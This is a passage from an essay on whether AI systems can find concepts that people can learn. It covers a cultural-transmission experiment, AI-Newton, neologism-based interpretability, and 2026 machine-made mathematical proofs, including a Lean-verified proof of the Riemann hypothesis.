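A concept becomes part of human culture only if people who learn it can teach others. Brinkmann and colleagues tested whether people would keep passing on a strategy found by a machine. Their 1,155 participants played a game in which they made ten moves through a network, and each move could lose them up to 50 points or earn them up to 400. The best strategy was to accept losses early on, because only the losing links led to the ones worth 400 points. Most people avoided the losses and never reached the 400-point links.

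The researchers set up 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half the groups, three players in the first generation were machines that had learned the game by trial and error. Later players saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and copied that player's moves before playing by themselves. They knew some players might be machines, but not which ones. Every network was different, so memorising a sequence of moves wouldn't help.

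In the groups without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the groups that began with machines, 90% of the first learners chose to copy a machine. The strategy survived to the last generation in 9 of these 15 groups. The groups that started with machines still scored higher four generations later, but their lead had shrunk from about 405 points to about 229.

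Many players also understood what they were doing. In each generation of learners in the groups with machines, between 30% and 50% wrote that one should deliberately accept losses, compared with almost nobody in the other groups. The next generation didn't see these explanations, as the players knew, so the strategy spread through demonstrations alone.

Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's strategy can last among people if they are unlikely to discover it themselves, can learn it, and can see that it is better than the alternatives. In their computer simulation, machines made no lasting difference when learners copied someone at random instead of choosing a high scorer. The last condition may be hard to meet outside games because people can't always tell whose ideas are better.

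The experiment doesn't show that people can pass on a new concept, because anyone who has paid for training to get a better job already understands accepting a loss for a later gain. The players only needed to learn that this would work in the game. They also had much less practice than the machines, which trained on 1,000 networks, while the people in the first generation trained on six.

### Rediscovering physics

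Chess players had to infer AlphaZero's concepts from examples, but AI-Newton (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) expresses the physical concepts it builds as formulas. It is not a language model and had no physics texts to learn from. Its designers gave it data from 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and slopes. It started with positions, times and the objects involved, and could combine quantities using algebra and calculus.

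AI-Newton defined velocity as the rate at which position changes. It defined a ball's mass by how far the ball stretched a spring it hung from. In some runs, it also defined mass by how fast a ball on a spring oscillated, and detected that the two definitions gave the same values. Physicists call the first quantity gravitational mass and the second inertial mass.

The program arrived at energy by repairing a law that had failed. When balls collide elastically, the total of mv² stays the same, where m is mass and v is speed. This fails for a ball on a spring. Suppose a ball with a mass of 2 passes the middle of its swing at a speed of 2, and stops when it has stretched the spring by 1. The value of mv² falls from 8 to 0. But if the spring has a stiffness k of 8 and x is how far it has stretched, then

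mv² + kx² = 8

at both points, and at every point in between. AI-Newton looks for simple extra terms like kx² that make a broken law hold again. It found about 90 concepts and 50 general laws in an average run, including the conservation of energy, Newton's second law and the law of gravitation.

This shows that a program can construct useful abstractions that nobody gave it in finished form. Fang and colleagues somewhat overstate the result when they say the program had no prior physical knowledge, because they chose experiments that isolate the relevant quantities, generated the data from known equations, and designed the program to treat any conserved quantity as a promising concept, which physicists took centuries to learn to do. Everything the program found was already in textbooks, so it added no new concepts to physics.

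### Words for what a model represents

Language models are harder to study because researchers usually describe their activations with existing words. Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words for human concepts that people want to teach a model and for a model's concepts that people want to understand.

Hewitt and colleagues start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. Using a familiar word for a machine's concept can hide the difference. In 2017, OpenAI found that the activity of a single unit in a network tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called the unit the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would label its concept separately, for example as "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

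They also think that people settle on a suitable level of detail because words have to be useful. Nobody needs a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table. Similarly, a complete list of a network's calculations would be accurate but would not help anyone understand the network. A good word covers many cases and can combine with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat".

Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long enough description in ordinary English might explain any concept a machine has, but argue that people would find it very hard to think or talk about houses if they had to describe one every time. Their proposal therefore doesn't depend on machines having concepts that English can't express. A concept that people can define in familiar terms, such as complex numbers, can still be valuable.

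To train a new word, researchers add it to the model's vocabulary and give it a vector of its own. They then adjust only that vector and leave the model's weights alone. According to *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), the vector can start as a copy of the vector for an unrelated word. The researchers put the new word into requests such as "Give me a ___ answer", pair them with answers that fit the concept, and change the vector to reduce

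loss = −log P(fitting answer | request containing the new word)

If each vector has 4,000 entries, training the new word changes 4,000 numbers and leaves the model's billions of weights unchanged. The word can therefore only bring out something the model could already do, which makes the method a reasonable way to label an abstraction the model already has.

Hewitt and colleagues trained three words as examples. One let them control the length of a model's answers, and another made its answers more varied. Both words express human concepts, so people were teaching the model. The third word stood for the model's own concept of a good answer, and the researchers argue that using it can help people understand that concept.

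Only the third example concerns a machine's concept, and that concept is a variant of one people already have. The model may judge answers by unusual standards, but so may a person with strange taste. Getting a model to use the word also doesn't show that people have learned the concept. To show that, people would have to study answers the model calls good in this sense, then predict which new answers it would call good more accurately than people who relied on the ordinary meaning of "good".

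A new word doesn't necessarily express a new concept. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) notes that it is easy to get a model to coin plausible jargon from Greek or Latin roots. It also reports that models can work with new words that have no direct English equivalent. This is evidence that models can acquire unfamiliar concepts from people, but teaching people a model's new concepts would also require people to learn from the model.

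### Whether better models will be harder to read

Hewitt and colleagues expect human and machine concepts to diverge once machines do better than people, because people by definition don't yet know how to do what such a machine does. Others expect the concepts to converge as models improve. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who studies the internal workings of neural networks, has conjectured that very simple models are easy to understand and more capable ones are harder, because their abstractions are confused. As models approach human ability, he expects their abstractions to become clearer and more like ours, which would make the models easier to understand again. Once models pass us, he expects their abstractions to become increasingly alien and the models harder to understand.

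AlphaZero fits the last part of this conjecture fairly well. It plays far better than any person, and Schut and colleagues struggled to put its new concepts into words. But researchers could still read many human concepts from its network, and one program can't show how readability changes with ability. To test the conjecture, researchers would have to apply the same methods to a series of increasingly capable models. They would also have to look for alien concepts, because a model could have many of those as well as all the human ones.

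Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, says that recent research suggests AI systems can develop and use abstract concepts that people can't immediately understand. He cites *Thinking Without Words*, a 2026 paper by Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo on models that reason with an "abstract chain-of-thought" instead of ordinary words. But a model whose reasoning people can't read may still be using only concepts they already have, just as shorthand that most people can't read may record an ordinary business letter. To establish that a model has a new concept, someone would have to decode its reasoning, or show that no translation into familiar concepts preserves what the reasoning does.

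### The missing experiment on language models

None of this research has yet taught people a new concept found in a language model, and nobody seems to have run the equivalent of the grandmaster experiment with one. Researchers can find concepts in language models and change the models' answers by altering those concepts, but they have mostly done this with concepts that already have names.

Part of the AlphaZero method would carry over to language models. Researchers could look for a direction that separates a model's successful attempts from its failed ones on problems a verifier can check, much as the original method separated favoured chess moves from rejected ones. They could then test whether strengthening that direction helps the model with new problems.

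Showing that the concept is new would be harder. AlphaZero never saw a human game, so researchers could compare its games with a separate human record. A language model learns from the human record, so any unfamiliar concept might come from an obscure book or article in its training data. Researchers could partly solve this by comparing the model before and after reinforcement learning and keeping only the concepts that appeared during that stage. Experts would still have to search for earlier versions of those concepts under other names.

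Teaching the concept might be easier than it was in chess, because a language model can both demonstrate the concept and explain it. But its explanation might not describe what it does, just as models can define a concept correctly and then misapply it. The best test would be whether people who studied the concept solved more new problems than people who spent the same time studying the model's solutions to unrelated problems.

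## What the mathematical results of 2026 show

Nobody has yet taught people a new concept found in a language model, but mathematicians now have hundreds of machine-made proofs where they can look for one. Mathematics suits this search because text can define its objects and a computer can check its proofs, so people can be sure a result is correct before anyone understands the argument.

### Solutions, methods and concepts

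A machine can solve a problem without finding a method that works on others, and it can find a method without forming a new concept. For example, someone might conjecture that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n, because it is prime for every n from 0 to 39. Calculating the value at n = 40 disproves the conjecture, since the result is 1,681, or 41 × 41, but that calculation is of almost no use for other problems.

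In 1824, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no formula using only arithmetic and roots solves every equation of the fifth degree. A few years later, Évariste Galois studied the ways to rearrange an equation's solutions without changing the relations between them. For x² − 2 = 0, swapping √2 and −√2 leaves their sum at 0 and their product at −2. Galois showed that the structure of these rearrangements, which mathematicians now call a group, determines whether a formula exists. People could also use this concept on other problems. As *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out, mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's framework transformed algebra.

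### What a proof checker can establish

Many of the results of 2026 come with proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one can write the numbers as 2m and 2n, then rewrite 2m + 2n as 2(m + n). In Lean, each step has to follow from a definition, an axiom or an earlier result. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks every step and would reject one that rewrote 2m + 2n as 2(m − n).

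Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains why having one computer program check another's work isn't circular. Language models are statistical, while the kernel that does the checking follows fixed rules of logic. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

The kernel doesn't check whether a theorem means what people think it means. If a file defined "prime" to exclude 2, Lean would accept a proof that every prime is odd. So people still have to read the definitions and the final statement, though they can skip everything in between.

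### From May to September

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a square give four such pairs, but two equilateral triangles that share a side give five. Erdős conjectured that as n increases, the largest possible number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved this. Mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true, according to Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*

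Erdős's conjecture concerns a rate of growth, so no single arrangement of points could refute it the way n = 40 refutes the prime formula. The model needed a general method for constructing larger and larger arrangements. But a new construction doesn't have to involve a new concept, and a correct disproof doesn't show that this one did.

In August, Anthropic's Claude produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. Anthropic reports that Claude worked largely by itself for eleven days, and that the only mathematics people wrote was a one-line statement of the theorem. Since people already had a proof, this is evidence of how reliably a model can handle a long argument, not of a new idea.

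OpenAI's next major claim concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how the velocity u of a fluid changes:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

Here p is the pressure, ν measures how thick the fluid is, and f is any outside force. A smooth flow might always stay smooth, or it might break down, for instance by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. Determining which is true is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. In September, OpenAI announced that its agents had found a breakdown in a version of the problem with a smooth outside force. The agents took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

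It is unclear how many of the ideas came from the model. Hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted about progress that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had made on the problem. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that their work built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Buckmaster and Alpöge alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. If they are right, the model's achievement was carrying out a human plan. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed a stronger result, a breakdown with no outside force.

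### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, arranged in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. Most of the results came from one fixed procedure and took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports.

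About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error that also affected the other two, and it revised 14 more. Lean is good at catching sign errors, so the withdrawals are a reason to distrust the unchecked proofs more than the checked ones. The withdrawals don't provide an error rate, because hardly anyone had read the other manuscripts.

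Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) collects mathematicians' reactions. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors that might be serious. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop", while Hector Pasten, in Chile, found better citation of other people's work in the ones he looked at.

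Specialists have said most about the ideas in one result, which shows that the Riemann zeta function is never zero where the real part of its input is greater than 7/8. This is a step towards the Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of Oxford calls the result a colossal shock, but told the Hindustan Times (*AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*) that the proof uses many things people had already "toyed with". He suggests that people may have lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together. The proof looks like a very difficult combination of known tools.

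The model may also have posed some of the problems in the release itself. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suggested this because some problems were very specific or went against what experts believed, and they doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. If the mathematicians are right, the model did some of the work that often leads to new concepts, because choosing a good question requires a sense of what matters in a subject. Checking this would require seeing the prompts, which OpenAI hasn't published. The company didn't respond when *Scientific American* asked about the suggestion.

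### Alpöge, Claude and the Riemann hypothesis

For a number s whose real part is greater than 1, the zeta function is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians have a standard way to extend the Riemann zeta function to every complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2.

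These zeros determine how far the number of primes can differ from the number expected. A standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers, and is off by about 38,000. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number counted up to, which for a trillion is a million.

In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had found a weaker result about the zeros while trying. Anthropic described this as extending mathematicians' existing ideas. On 20 November, Alpöge posted a four-page note announcing that he and Claude had a complete proof. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. Claude had also written a version in ordinary mathematical language, but Alpöge considered its more than 250,000 pages unreadable.

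According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he started from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's general strategy was to count the solutions of an equation by constructing a polynomial that has a repeated zero at each one. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats. So if each of N solutions is a zero m times over, then

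N × m ≤ D, and therefore N ≤ D / m

A polynomial of degree 100 whose zeros each repeat ten times has at most ten distinct zeros. We can use derivatives to find how often a zero repeats. For example, (x − 1)² and its derivative 2(x − 1) are both zero at x = 1, so the zero there repeats. But a whole number such as 12 has no derivative, so this strategy doesn't carry over directly to ordinary primes.

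Alpöge's substitute is a chain of "theta lifts". A theta lift is an established way to turn one automorphic form, a highly symmetric function, into another with different symmetries. According to Freedom Bunker's account of the note, *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026), the lifts stand in for the repeated zeros. Reports differ on whether Alpöge credits himself or Claude with the idea of using a chain, but they agree that Claude worked out how long it should be. Its length is about the square root of the size of the sum over primes that the proof must bound. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

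Alpöge also wrote that he had not mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) mentions higher-rank automorphic forms as an example. In a footnote, he warned that his account of the parts Claude worked out came from a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense". His note is therefore good evidence of how he and Claude divided the work, but weaker evidence of how the proof works. According to Omni's *AI-chefen*, the Montreal number theorist Andrew Granville called the note messy and thought Alpöge should have explained the proof better before releasing it.

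### What the checks confirmed

On 21 November, the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, declared full confidence in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they had established:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct.
2. Alpöge's code compiles without errors.
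3. The code proves exactly that statement. Two independent tools confirmed this.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it.

The statement was already in Mathlib, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes, so nobody could have tailored it to the proof. In ordinary notation, it reads:

If ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

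The condition s ≠ 1 is there because Lean gives every function a value everywhere, even though ζ(1) is undefined.

The generalised Riemann hypothesis makes the same claim about a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. These give each term of the sum a weight that depends on the remainder when one divides by a fixed number. Dividing by 4 gives

L(s) = 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …

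The joint statement certifies only the original Riemann Hypothesis, but the code also contains a proof of the generalised hypothesis, which others have checked. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that two independent kernels accepted all five main theorems, one of which covers every Dirichlet L-function. The theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden assumption. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reached the same result at the University of Waterloo.

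Machine checks strongly support the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians also study other L-functions, and Alpöge said only that he expects a further result, the extended Riemann hypothesis, to follow "with more time".

By early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its prize, because it wrote the rules before AI systems could do this kind of work. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that mathematicians were also examining a separate 900-page draft, which Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If that draft is correct, people could have proved the hypothesis without AI at about the same time.

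### Known tools, a new method or a new concept

In March, Terence Tao of UCLA said that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. This was a prediction, and the proof itself might contain neither.

Specialists who have looked at the proof are cautious. Keating's first impression was that it uses "completely different ingredients" from OpenAI's result on the zeta function. James Maynard, also at Oxford, thinks it is too early to say how much of it is deep theory-building and how much uses existing techniques. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the result, says mathematicians know the proof is correct but don't know what it is.

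In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador used automatic analysis of the proof's text and code to map which fields of mathematics it draws on. He says that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, and he compares Claude's approach to the way Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess by searching further ahead. Zador points out that he is not a mathematician. His map can show the proof's breadth, but it couldn't reveal a new field because it sorts each step into an existing one.

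Pagel rejects the idea that brute force can solve such problems. She says the systems work more like a research team, proposing a strategy, dividing the problem into smaller claims and abandoning dead ends. She expects the proof to contain new connections between branches of mathematics or even new techniques, though nobody knows where. Her description is compatible with the brute-force one, because a system can search a huge number of possibilities and still find a useful abstraction, as AlphaZero seems to have done.

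If Alpöge's account is right, the proof contains a new method, which replaces repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts to extend Stepanov's strategy to a setting where it had not worked. Theta lifts are not new, but the chain might lead to a new concept, because mathematicians have wanted something that does for whole numbers what repeated zeros do for polynomials. It would have to be useful for other problems too, and nobody has yet shown that it is.

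Rubinstein has begun to put the argument into a form that people can study. With the help of several AI models, he wrote a 265-page draft that covers only the zeta function. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, then reduces that bound to thirteen hypotheses in classical language. It doesn't prove these hypotheses, and Rubinstein calls it a work in progress. The draft also lists the published results that the Lean proof uses, which should help specialists tell what is new from what Claude took from the literature.

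### The value of a proof nobody understands

Whether these results exceed human mathematics also depends on what mathematics is supposed to produce. The mathematician Bill Thurston thought it should produce "clarity and understanding", and that theorems alone were not enough. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) supports this view with an example from his own research. He proved a theorem in a few pages once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that a theorem of roughly that kind should exist and finding a framework in which it was easy to state.

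Bessis later used one of those definitions to solve a well-known problem, which made his reputation. He thinks the definitions were the better work, though mathematicians give more credit for theorems. His example is persuasive evidence that the hard part can be finding the right definition. But it also shows that people recognise a good definition by what it helps them prove, and a machine's definitions could pass that test too.

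Tao takes a similar view. In a public lecture in July, later published as *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), he argued that mathematicians should care less about who proves something first and more about "digestion", which includes explaining a proof, checking it, publishing it and finding "its right proof rather than its first proof". McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes the lecture alongside an October interview in which Tao said that mathematics was entering an industrial era and losing something in the process.

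A proof can be useful even if nobody understands it. As Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". They can now drop the "if". So David Manderscheid, a mathematician at the University of Tennessee, goes too far when he argues in CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* (2026) that mathematics loses its value if nobody understands why it is true, because people can't then apply it. But he is right that a bare proof doesn't help people extend its ideas to new problems.

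The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes Eugenia Cheng, who doesn't think the proof is mathematics. She compares it to inventing a helicopter that can reach the top of Everest and calling that mountaineering. The comparison makes sense if the purpose of mathematics is for people to do it, but it has no bearing on whether the machine found a new abstraction in producing the proof.

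Other mathematicians expect machines to build theories as well as prove theorems. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years and would propose new conjectures and insightful definitions. The Riemann proof makes it more credible that machines will prove theorems at that level. It is weaker evidence that they will propose good conjectures and definitions, because people chose the problem and no one has yet identified a definition in the proof that they want to use elsewhere.

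### Whether an unread proof contains an abstraction

A computer could prove that the whole numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 by doing 99 additions. That proof doesn't contain the idea of pairing 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which gives 50 pairs that each add up to 101. Someone studying the additions might think of pairing, but the idea would be her own. A proof that used the pairing would contain the idea even if nobody read the proof, because it would include a general step that also works for other lists of numbers.

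The Riemann proof can't consist only of steps like the 99 additions. Computers had already confirmed the hypothesis for the first 12 trillion zeros, as Pagel mentions, but this didn't prove it, because there are infinitely many zeros. A finite proof has to cover them all with general statements that leave out the differences between cases, so the code expresses abstractions. Many are certainly human, since the proof builds on Mathlib and published results. The question is whether any useful ones are new.

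A written abstraction becomes a concept only when a person or a machine reasons with it. Claude may have formed a new concept while looking for the proof, but nobody seems to have searched its activations for one. Or it may have found the right chain of lifts by trying many possibilities, without representing what they had in common. The finished code doesn't show which happened, just as a correct answer to a grid puzzle doesn't show which rule the solver used.

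On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a much shorter Lean proof of the same five theorems. It has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, and Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted it. The shorter length may be a sign of abstraction, because one general lemma can replace thousands of special cases, but removing repetition and writing denser code also shorten a proof. The same team's more readable edition has about 300,000 lines, so style alone can change the length by a factor of about four.

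Mathematicians could learn more by finding the definitions in the short version that are not in the earlier literature, then checking which of them help with other problems. Those definitions would also suit a teaching experiment like the one with the chess grandmasters.

### Which results exceed what people do

The results provide good evidence for some senses of "exceed" and very little for others.

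| Result | Position in early December 2026 | Ideas | Sense in which it may exceed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | OpenAI announced a disproof in May | A general construction | Reliability, since experts expected the opposite answer |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | OpenAI has a Lean proof, but the origin of the ideas is in dispute | Possibly an existing human plan | Reliability in carrying out a long argument |
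| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | About 42% of main results had Lean proofs at release; three manuscripts withdrawn | Mostly familiar in the zeta result; often unclear elsewhere | Breadth, and reliability where Lean has checked the proofs |
| Riemann hypothesis, including the version for Dirichlet L-functions | Independent checkers accept the proof | Probably a new method; possibly a new concept | Breadth and reliability; perhaps a new but learnable concept |

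The case for reliability applies to the model and the proof checker together. The model is not reliable alone, because it makes sign errors in some manuscripts, but people can use Lean to keep the proofs that work. The Riemann proof is the strongest evidence for breadth, because it used mathematics that Alpöge, an accomplished number theorist, had not mastered. Other specialists know that mathematics, so its concepts were not beyond people in general.

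None of the results is good evidence of an unlearnable concept. Length alone doesn't make a proof's concepts unlearnable, and Sernau's version shows that most of the 17 million lines were unnecessary. Better evidence would be a definition that the proof needs, that fits no existing theory, and that number theorists still can't use after years of trying to explain it to one another.
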